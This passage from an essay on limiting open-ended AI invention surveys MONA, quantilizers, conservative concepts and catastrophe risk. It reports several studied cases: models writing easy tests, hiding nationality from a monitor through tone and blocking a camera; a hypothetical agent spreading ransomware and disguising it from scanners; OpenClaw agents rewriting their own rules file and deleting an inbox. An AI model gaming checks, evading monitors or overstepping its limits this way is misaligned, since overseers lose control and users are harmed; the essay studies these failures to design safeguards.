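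The same arithmetic makes small rates of cheating matter more in a search than in a conversation. If a search made 1,000 independent attempts at DeepSeek-V3's cheating rate of 0.6%, the chance that at least one cheated would be 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. If cheating also earned the highest score, the search would almost certainly return a solution that cheated.

### What the resulting agent pursues

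A better score would have prevented the strain on the reactor, but it may not be enough when a search produces an agent that can learn. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three levels at which aims can differ:

- The *ideal objective* is what the designers want, including things they might not think to mention, such as that nobody gets hurt.
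- The *explicit incentives* are what the search rewards.
- The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agent pursues.

A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt illustrates the gap between a reward and what the designers want. It could puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt over and over. Suppose the designers reward clean floors instead, but train the robot only in homes with dark dirt and pale carpets. The robot may learn to remove dark specks. It would get a perfect score in those homes, but elsewhere it would keep trying to remove the dark pattern from a rug. The reward would now be right, but the robot would have learned to pursue a different goal.

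Ecoffet and colleagues treat biological evolution as a search with these three levels, imagining that its ideal objective was to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce. Humans, the agents it produced, mostly don't pursue either of these directly. They want food, sex and company, which helped their ancestors survive and have children. Under modern conditions, these desires serve evolution's incentive less well. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does, and people use contraception.

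Safety researchers usually regard such a departure as a failure that should be prevented. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that humanity's own departure was largely good. People used their reason, which had evolved because it helped them survive, to question their own desires and to pursue love, justice and knowledge. A society that maximised reproduction would have eliminated most of this as waste.

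They contrast this with a well-known imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the planet to do so. The machine causes this catastrophe without ever departing from its objective, so keeping an agent faithful to its reward helps only to the extent that the reward is good.

This is a fair point, but people are not neutral judges of it, because we approve of the departure as the ones who departed. If evolution had cared about the number of our descendants, contraception would have been a disaster for it, and the designers of an inventive machine would be in evolution's position. An agent that outgrew its reward might move closer to what its designers wanted or further away, and the human example shows only that the happier outcome is possible.

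Attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results too. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". Australians released cane toads to control a pest, but the toads harmed the country's wildlife without affecting the pest. Breeders control which animals reproduce and can see the results in each generation, but nobody could do either once the toads were loose.

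### Systems that keep inventing

Most of the searches above stop when they have a good enough answer. An open-ended system keeps producing new things, as evolution and human technology do. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that any superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended. They define open-endedness in terms of an observer who studies what the system has produced so far and tries to predict what it will produce later.

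Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's average error in predicting the system's *T*-th product after studying the first *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty.** For every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later product *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). If the observer stops studying at any point, there will always be something further ahead that is harder to predict.
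- **Learnability.** Whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*). The more products the observer has studied, the better the predictions get.

Random static on a television fails the novelty condition. Once the observer has learned that every dot is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than the next one. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of picture fails the learnability condition, because seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the new ones.

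Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. To make it explore, he rewarded it whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had stored. The agent quickly left its starting room, but then got stuck in a part of the first town with rippling water, waving flowers and people walking about. The movement kept producing new screens, so the agent earned more reward by staying to watch than by setting off for the next town.

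Suppose a person watches the agent and treats each screen as one of its products. For a few minutes the person can learn things such as how the flowers and waves move. After that, only chance events are left to predict, such as which way a passer-by will turn. The ten-thousandth screen is no harder to predict than the thousandth, so the novelty condition fails. Further watching doesn't improve the person's predictions, so the learnability condition fails too. By this definition the agent was not open-ended. Its own measure of novelty kept going up because it counted any sufficiently different picture as new, whether or not there was anything to learn from it.

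Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. It still could not have stayed open-ended forever, because the game has a finite amount of content. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned from a pool of 25 billion possible tasks and still began to run out of novelty after about a month.

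AlphaGo passes the test for human observers, at least within Go. Players can learn from its strategies, but further training keeps producing new ones that beat them again.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it. An engineer could learn a great deal from a series of new aircraft designs, but a mouse could learn nothing. An AI system might likewise keep inventing things that other machines could learn from but people could no longer understand. It would then no longer be open-ended for people, which Hughes and colleagues regard as a safety problem as well as a practical one, because people cannot oversee inventions they do not understand.

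### Why nobody can check everything in advance

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the novelty condition to argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. Suppose an inspector studies everything a system has produced up to time *t*, approves the system and then stops studying it. A standard measure of prediction error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the inspector gave to what happened, so a smaller *p* means a larger error. Under the novelty condition, any future invention will be followed by a later one that the inspector would, on average, have thought less likely.

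Suppose the inspector lists every invention with at least a one-in-a-million chance of coming next at each step, and checks each for danger. As long as the system produces only inventions on the list, the error cannot exceed −log(1/1,000,000), which is about 13.8 using natural logarithms. If the average error rises above 13.8, the system must have some chance of producing an invention the inspector never checked. Extending the list to include one-in-a-billion inventions only raises this threshold to 20.7.

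This argument has a gap. The novelty condition requires the error to keep rising but allows it to stay below a limit. The error could go from 13 to 13.4 to 13.6 to 13.7 and so on, with each step half the size of the last, and never reach 13.8. The definition therefore does not rule out an open-ended system that could be checked completely. But the inspector would need to know in advance that the error had such a ceiling, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that about a system that was still inventing.

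An unforeseen invention is not necessarily dangerous. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone do not imply that a system will stop serving human values. The argument shows only that approval at one time can't guarantee safety later, not that harm will follow. In everyday terms, nobody can know exactly what a machine will invent next year without inventing it today.

People can still check each invention when it appears, or set limits that apply to every invention, including those they didn't foresee. NASA could reject any bracket that had a natural frequency below 100 hertz without having imagined its shape. The reactor team's rule about the coils likewise applied to every controller the search might find.

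The learnability condition also favours repeated inspections over one very thorough inspection at the start, because someone who continues to study an open-ended system will predict its next invention better than someone who stopped a year ago. Repeated inspections are also necessary if the system can change itself. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about an agent built with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The agent set up a nightly task that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

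## Limits on which ideas the machine may pursue

A search keeps whatever scores best, so one way to make it safer is to rule some ideas out however well they score. Researchers have proposed at least four ways to do this. All of them rule out some good inventions along with the bad ones, but some rule out far more good ones than others.

### Forbidding listed means

The simplest limit is a list of things that the machine may not use or do. The fusion team set such a limit when it barred its controller from using some of the coils, and lost very little by it. Bans suit machines that, like the reactor, have few parts and well-known hazards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that manages a data centre. Engineers can confine it to settings they know are safe and let it operate freely within them.

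A machine that can do almost anything is harder to confine, because it usually has many routes to the same result and a list of forbidden routes blocks only the ones somebody thought of. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its owners did not foresee this, but they catch it because they scan all outgoing code. If they then train the agent not to set off the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

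Engineers often patch a machine by adding a ban after each failure. This works only if somebody notices the failure, can fix it without ruining the machine, and can switch the machine off to install the fix, all before the damage is serious.

An agent can also lose its list. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent whose user had told it to ask before acting on emails. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed it and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely.

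Because a list of bans rules out very few ideas, it loses little of the benefit and provides only weak protection. It is still worth having for any hazard that people already know about.

### Staying close to known safe examples

A stricter approach is to list what the machine *may* do. An ordinary classifier learns a boundary between good and bad examples and puts everything on one side or the other, including things unlike any it has seen. A *conservative concept* accepts only what closely resembles the known good examples. NASA could apply one by having its software propose only brackets that differ by no more than a few millimetres from one that has already flown.

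Sheth and colleagues suggest a similar limit for open-ended systems. Let *d*(*x*, *s*) measure how much a new idea *x* differs from a known safe example *s*. The machine may pursue *x* only if *d*(*x*, *s*) ≤ ε for some safe example *s*. The machine invents very little if ε is small, but it can reach dangerous ideas if ε is large.

But no choice of ε will work well if small differences can be deadly. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, has just one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than methanol, but a small dose of methanol can blind a person. Most simple measures of chemical similarity would rate the two as very similar. Farquhar and colleagues make the same complaint about the common practice of penalising a model for straying from its original behaviour. They argue that the size of the change is not directly related to how dangerous the new behaviour is or how hard it is for people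 to supervise.

The safe region can also grow. If the designers add each approved invention to the list of safe examples, a hundred approvals could take the machine as far as 100ε from where it started. Sheth and colleagues also propose a limit on how much successive inventions may differ in novelty or complexity. This would give people time to study each invention before the next one arrived, but it would not stop the safe region from growing.

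This limit would rule out strange ideas that turn out to be valuable. A Go program that had to stay close to human games, for example, would never have played move 37. Dharna and colleagues cite a claim by the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman that the stepping stones to a complex success are rarely intuitive and rarely score well. If that is right, a machine kept close to past successes would also miss ordinary-looking inventions that it could reach only through strange ones.

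*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that looked for training methods to make models less sycophantic and less power-seeking. In some runs, an agent could test a proposal only if a second model, which could search the web, scored it above 60 for surprise. A rejection used up one of the agent's turns, but it could try again without limit. The filtered run did better than the unfiltered one on sycophancy and equally well on power-seeking. This shows that machines can invent well under a filter on proposals. Because this filter removed familiar ideas without worsening the results, the experiment is also a small piece of evidence against a rule that would allow only familiar ideas.

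### Rewarding only steps that a person can judge beforehand

Suppose a machine works for a month on a new battery, and the battery does well in its final test. Ordinary trial-and-error training then reinforces all the steps that led to that result, including any that raised the score without making the battery better. A person who reviewed the steps one at a time might not have objected to any of them, if each looked harmless and only the combination produced the misleading score.

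Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, devised a training method that removes the reward for such tricks. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. A step earns credit for the reward it brings at once, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what happened next. If *rᵢ* is the immediate reward for step *i* and *aᵢ* is the overseer's approval, the training tries to raise:

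- in ordinary training, *rᵢ* plus all the rewards for later steps
- in MONA, *rᵢ* + *aᵢ*

A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's forecasts. It gains nothing by setting up a trick at step 1 to exploit at step 3, because the reward at step 3 doesn't count towards step 1.

The team tried this with a language model that first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A grader checked that each test was valid and correct, but not that the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

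In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone. It wrote favourably about a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, and much more doubtfully about an English teacher with identical finances. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

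The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began, so the penalty may not explain its secrecy. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned more for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information.

The third experiment was a grid game in which an agent got a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game as soon as it detected a box going in. Agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. The team also varied how far ahead the agent looked. Looking further generally improved its play and made cheating more likely.

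The overseer's ignorance of the outcome proved essential. When the team let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval, the agent went back to hinting at nationality.

These results demonstrate the idea well, but the researchers built the settings to bring out this kind of cheating, and the two with language models had only two steps. A fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The team expected ordinary training to make the agents collude. The agents experimented with collusion, for example by opening at 0.0001 to signal a high price limit and at 0.01 to signal a low one, but they never settled on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

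MONA does not stop cheating that takes only one step. The programming model could still have written a program that recognised the ten tests and returned the expected answers. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that would be for a superintelligence. MONA also does not stop a model from cheating for reasons it picked up elsewhere.

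This method limits invention because the machine won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to get this way. The machine can still outperform its overseer, though. The researchers prove that if the approvals are an expert's accurate forecasts of how well the expert would do from each position, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert. But it improves on the expert by looking only one step ahead, while ordinary training can look ahead to the end.

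They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because people can usually still detect cheating and patch it. Whether MONA would be worth using later depends on the kind of invention. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a result even if people can't understand how the machine reached it, so ruling out methods people can't understand would lose a lot and gain little. The case for MONA is much stronger where the final test is easy to cheat and a failure would be serious.

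### Choosing at random from the better proposals

The fourth limit makes the machine try less hard to find the highest-scoring idea, without excluding any idea that people might ordinarily propose. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called such a machine a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it starts with a pool of ordinary proposals, such as the ones people would make, weighted by how likely people are to make them. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 100%, the machine imitates people. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it becomes an ordinary search that always picks the highest-scoring proposal.

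In MIRI's example, a machine told to reduce cancer could score very well by causing more deaths from another disease, so that fewer people lived long enough to get cancer. People hardly ever propose this, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it.

The attraction of the method is that its risk has a ceiling. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely proposals and *q* is 1%. The quantilizer picks one of the top ten, so each of those has a chance of 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000. Its chance has risen a hundredfold, which is 1/*q*, and the chance of every other proposal has fallen to zero. In general, if *D*(*a*) is the probability of proposal *a* in the ordinary pool and *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, then

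*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) ÷ *q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that proposal *a* would do, which is never less than zero. Multiply both sides by *c*(*a*) and add up over all proposals:

expected harm from the quantilizer = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm from an ordinary proposal

This holds even if nobody knows which proposals are harmful. If one ordinary proposal in a million is catastrophic and *q* is 1%, the quantilizer's risk of choosing a catastrophic one is at most 100 times that, or 1 in 10,000.

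The scorer from the last section, in which one candidate in a hundred triggers a bug that adds a huge bonus, shows how the method performs. With a large pool, a quantilizer does as follows:

| *q* | Chance that the pick triggered the bug | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.0 |

The bound gives exactly the figures in the middle column, because every bugged candidate is near the top of the ranking. A moderate *q* is much better than taking the winner of a big search, which was worth nothing on average. But the scores rise all the way down the table, so someone who saw only them would want to keep going. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance, at growing risk, until a failure that may be sudden.

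The bound is also useless for very rare inventions. Suppose only one ordinary proposal in ten million is the invention people want. To be sure of picking it, even with a perfect score, the quantilizer needs a *q* of one in ten million. With the same one-in-a-million base risk, the bound on the chance of catastrophe is 10, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1.

A larger *q* doesn't help. If *q* is one in 100,000, the risk is at most 10%, but the chance of picking the invention is only 1%. The bound on the risk is always ten times the chance of success, because catastrophes are ten times as common in the pool as the invention. So the guarantee is valuable only if good answers are much more common than disasters, which is probably true of brackets but may not be true of the inventions people most want from a superintelligence. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch took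 about a million attempts to find a useful new rule for packing objects into bins. Later attempts built on earlier ones, so they were not draws from a fixed pool, but the number suggests how rare useful ideas can be.

Using a quantilizer repeatedly adds to the risk. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, 1,000 uses could bring the total to nearly 10%. The problem is worse if a catastrophe takes two choices that are harmless separately. At a *q* of 1%, each choice could become 100 times as likely, and the pair 10,000 times as likely. A pair that ordinary proposers would choose once in a million tries could then come up once in a hundred.

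All this assumes a pool of proposals with a known, low risk, and *Embedded Agency* raises the problem of how to obtain one. Even if people could recognise every harmful proposal on sight, they would have to examine about three million and find none harmful to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million were harmful.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out another weakness. The guarantee is about harm, so it offers little protection if ordinary proposals often do great harm that equally great benefits cancel out. Suppose one proposal in 100 does 1,000 points of damage, another one in 100 does 1,000 points of good, and the score leaves out both effects. Proposals are harmless on average, but a 1% quantilizer might pick a damaging one every time.

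Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, training them on recordings of human play. In each game, a program that maximised the score found a way to score points without playing as intended. One was supposed to drive a car to a finishing line but earned points for being further right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. Another leaned forward and fell over instead of walking, and the third trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. The quantilizers did better than these programs by the true measure of success. A 1% quantilizer was also much better at walking than a program that imitated the human players, but quantilizers were slightly worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a useful guarantee.

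A machine told only to do well enough could meet its target by building a second machine that maximises the score. MIRI notes that a quantilizer would avoid this if people would find it bizarre, but in 2026 proposing to build an AI system is very ordinary. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

### Whether speed, novelty and safety conflict

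Sheth and colleagues believe that costs like these are unavoidable. They describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They attribute this conflict to the nature of open-ended exploration rather than to bad engineering.

Sheth and colleagues support their claim with one example. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, and its users built up a registry of more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit then found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This example fits the claim but can't establish it without a slower or less inventive registry for comparison. They also give no proof, so the triangle is only a plausible assertion.

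Taken literally, the claim is false, because a badly designed system can improve in every respect at once. MONA's programming model cheated less than the model it was compared with and also wrote better programs. A more careful version would apply only to systems that are already as good as they can be, or to cases where something else is fixed.

Checking time is one such thing. Suppose ten inspectors have a total of 80 hours a day. If a familiar design takes two hours to check and a very new one takes 20, they can approve 40 familiar designs a day or four new ones. To approve more new ones, they would have to check each less thoroughly. The number of designs approved, their novelty and the thoroughness of the checks are therefore in conflict, but a tool that checked a new design in two hours would remove most of that conflict. The proof checker Lean has done something like this for mathematics,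 at least where correctness is the only worry.

The conflict may be harder to avoid if the machine also decides what counts as success. Cao and Yang warn that a mechanism for extending its own tests would make a system truly open-ended but also hard to constrain. They call designing such constraints an open problem, as important as making the systems more capable.

A proof of impossibility needs exact definitions. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) supply them in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* for a different conflict, between helpfulness and harmlessness. They consider games in which a defender and an attacker have exactly opposite interests. Each player may be unable to work out the best strategy alone. An AI can, but both players will hear its advice. They prove that if the AI always tells the defender enough to play perfectly, the attacker can always play perfectly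 too. In nearly all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations.

In one of their examples, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places. Each player searches one place, and they share the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender gets three-quarters. If it announces the place to both, each still gets half, so the advice doesn't help the defender.

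The proof also shows how to avoid the conflict. An AI that can speak to the defender privately can be as helpful as possible without helping the attacker at all, and in some games it can help the defender alone by publicly revealing part of what it knows. Nobody has defined the trade-off among speed, novelty and safety precisely enough to say how it could be avoided.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies that want the same new technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, an agency decides what scientists study and whom they may tell, which probably slows progress badly. Nobody knows which arrangement between these extremes brings the most benefit for the least risk, but experiments could at least measure the trade-off.

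They propose a test called Selective Discovery, in which a search must find good designs without ever trying a catastrophic one. In the simplest version, a simulated robot must find as many new ways of moving as possible without once crashing into a wall. In a more ambitious version, the program keeps a map of many kinds of product, with the best example it has found of each. The researchers mark some kinds as wanted and others as forbidden, and the search must find excellent examples of the wanted kinds without ever finding a good example of a forbidden one. The test would show whether this is possible, and how much extra computing it takes to reach a given level of confidence.

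The word "ever" makes the test much harder than ordinary filtering. Discarding a bad design after trying it is fine in a simulation, but a real robot is already broken by then. A weakness of the test is that the search gets a list of forbidden kinds of design, but real dangers may not be on anybody's list. Researchers could deal with this by keeping some of the forbidden kinds secret and counting how often each limit let one through.

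### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks that limits on ideas would defeat their own purpose. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay from a 2019 collection, distinguishes ordinary AI from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means a program that can create explanations as people do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

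1. Creating new knowledge means guessing explanations and criticising them. Nobody can know beforehand which ideas this will take, and even the goals may change along the way. So the whole space of ideas must be open to the thinker.
2. All minds that can do this do it in fundamentally the same way, so they are all people, whatever they are made of.
3. Closing off part of a person's thoughts is wrong, and it damages the person's creativity.
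4. People treated like this are entitled to rebel, and sooner or later some of them will.

He concludes that the safe course is to give such machines full human rights and bring them up as members of an open society. He says they could be very dangerous, but only in the way that humans are.

Deutsch doesn't object to limits on the AI of his day. He points out that chess programs improved because programmers confined their attention more and more narrowly to promising moves. But a chess program cannot consider losing on purpose, playing for the most interesting position, or inventing a different game, as a person can.

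Deutsch's evidence that closed minds stop inventing comes from prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years, people with brains much like ours made almost no progress. He thinks this was because their cultures trained children so thoroughly to conform that nobody aspired to anything new. That may be part of the truth, but small populations and the lack of writing are obvious alternative explanations. He plays down population because ancient Athens achieved so much more than the rest of the world, which had far more people. But Athens had writing and trade, so the comparison is weak evidence about the Stone Age.

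Bounded systems do invent, which is the best reply to Deutsch's claim about the space of ideas. AlphaGo couldn't change the rules of Go, FunSearch could rewrite only one part of a program, and the reactor controller had lost some of its coils, yet all three found something new. Deutsch also wrote that people trying to build an AGI would have to give up the technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Developers have since used that technique, along with a great deal of human writing, to build the systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026.

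Deutsch could reasonably answer that these systems are still obedient programs and not AGIs, since people chose most of the problems and none of the systems decided that another question was more interesting. But if obedient programs can invent so much, people can get many inventions without building anything he would call a person.

He is right that any limit on ideas will shut out some good ones, and that nobody can tell in advance which. That is a reason to consider what we would lose with each limit, but it doesn't show that a machine barred from one area of ideas can't invent in others.

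The claim that any machine that creates knowledge is a person is also open to doubt, because a machine could perhaps explain things brilliantly without being able to suffer. Deutsch would say that a real thinker chooses its own goals and so has something to lose. That argument is more persuasive for a machine designed to choose its goals than for one that only answers questions.

His evidence about rebellion comes from human slaves and rebellious teenagers, who inherited a dislike of being controlled. A machine would not necessarily share that dislike, although one that learned from human writing may have picked it up. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers paying AI systems for their work and letting them spend the money more or less as they like, a more modest precaution than giving them full rights. A machine whose aims differed from ours would then have something to lose by rebelling.

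It can take a lot of resources to persuade a machine not to rebel. Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks a rebellion has a 1% chance of winning it all the world's resources. If it cares only about the average outcome, it will rebel unless people give it more than 1% of those resources. A machine that disliked risk would accept much less, so this precaution also depends on shaping what the machine wants.

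Deutsch is least convincing about superintelligence. He argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology will equalise. But speed is a large part of the worry, and so far technology has sped up the machines' thinking far more than ours.

### Limiting thoughts and limiting actions

A chemist may think about nerve gas, read about it and even work out a better recipe, but the law forbids making it. Deutsch objects to limits on what a mind can consider. He accepts limits on what a machine does, since he suggests that courts could fine a criminal AGI and so reduce its access to physical resources.

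Three of the four limits can work without restricting what the machine thinks about. Engineers could let it consider any design, then apply a ban, a closeness rule or a random choice only to the designs it hands over. This wastes some effort, because the machine may spend days on a design that the limits then rule out. But exploring forbidden designs might also help, since they can lead to permitted ones, just as the physicists gained a new insight from the reactor's discarded controller.

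MONA, by contrast, affects which strategies the agent learns. Deutsch would presumably dislike it, since he thinks a stream of external rewards and punishments is very harmful to a creative mind. But ordinary trial-and-error training also relies on a stream of rewards, so his objection applies to nearly all current AI development.

The distinction between thought and action is less helpful when an idea is dangerous as soon as someone reads it. If a machine only writes, giving someone instructions for making a virus is itself an action, so limits on what it shares must be based on the content of the ideas.

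### Whether limits could wrong the machine

If machines can be harmed, limiting them raises moral problems as well as practical ones. AI companies disagree about whether they can be. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced that from 12 November it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban covers only extreme cases, and users may still express frustration, write dark fiction or do research. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

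Suleyman later went further and called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). He argues that models will become very hard to control if developers tell them in training that their welfare matters.

Deutsch expects machines to rebel if people deny that they are persons, while Suleyman expects almost the opposite, that machines will become uncontrollable if people encourage them to think they matter. The two may be talking about different machines, since Deutsch thought the AI of 2019 could not be harmed. Developers could test Suleyman's prediction by training otherwise identical models with and without statements that the models matter, then comparing how strongly they resist correction.

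Anthropic's ban applies to cruelty by users and does not stop a developer from restricting what a model may propose. People accept similar restrictions at work, and an engineer whose employer forbids a certain alloy has not been wronged, although the engineer can resign and the model can't. If a machine's interests might matter, that is a reason to prefer filtering its finished designs to training it to want different things. As far as anyone knows, a machine loses nothing when a quantilizer picks its fourth-best idea instead of its best.

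## Dangerous inventions and limits on testing and release

A machine can stay within every limit on its ideas, do exactly what its user asked, and still produce something dangerous. Suppose a mathematician asks for a much faster way to find the prime factors of large numbers, and the machine supplies one. RSA, a system that protects much of the internet's traffic, is secure only while nobody can factor large numbers quickly, so anyone who read the machine's answer could use it to read other people's messages.

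### The urn

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are technologies that greatly help people, and grey ones do harm as well as good. A black ball, which nobody has drawn yet, is a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it", a definition quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*.

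In Aeon's *none of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe count nuclear weapons as a grey ball and think we were lucky that they are hard to build. The weapons require rare materials and large plants, so only a few governments have them. If glass, metal and an electric current had been enough, one angry person could have destroyed a city. Forgetting the method would not have helped for long, because later physicists would have rediscovered it.

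Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, countries can't reliably cooperate, and some people would cause destruction if they could. Bostrom says only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

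A small risk from each invention adds up over many inventions. Suppose each invention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 inventions is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a review stops nine in ten dangerous inventions before release, the chance for each falls to 1 in 10,000 and the total chance falls to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%.

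That is a big improvement, but faster invention can cancel it. If machines produced 10,000 inventions in the same period, the risk would rise back to 63%, and the review would have to stop 99% of the dangerous ones to bring it back down to 10%.

If the review also wrongly stops 5% of safe inventions, it blocks about 50 good ones in every 1,000 to prevent an average of 0.9 disasters. Blocking that many is clearly worthwhile if the disaster would end civilisation, but not if it would only lead to a minor product recall.

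The model leaves out several things that matter:

- **Protective inventions.** Some inventions, such as vaccines, make others less dangerous. If the first of the 1,000 inventions halved the risk of all the rest, the chance of a disaster without review would be about 39% instead of 63%. If it came halfway through, the chance would be 53%. So it helps to invent the protection early.
- **Linked risks.** Suppose there is a 10% chance that a whole field is treacherous, with one disaster per 100 inventions, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The average risk is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one disaster is only about 10%. The review helps less here. It lowers the chance only to about 6%, because a treacherous field gives it so many opportunities to fail.
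- **Other people's draws.** Many laboratories draw from the same urn. One that withholds a dangerous invention can't stop another from finding it.

### The lattice papers

Cryptographers had to deal with all three complications in 2026. Most of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one that large, but in 2024 the US standards agency NIST issued replacements, called post-quantum standards, that are designed to withstand it. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

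In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had helped researchers find a serious weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a further standard. The attack made the smallest version about 67 million times easier to crack, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No real system used HAWK, so the discovery did little harm.

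On 16 November, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers new results about lattices, as Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports. It also gave drafts to the US government. Rumours spread, and on 26 November *Nature* ran a story about a possible breakthrough. Three days later, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose cryptographic breaks. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). The engineer then had to explain that the group was independent and that the post was not an announcement.

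Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm beats earlier methods only on problems much larger than the ones in use.

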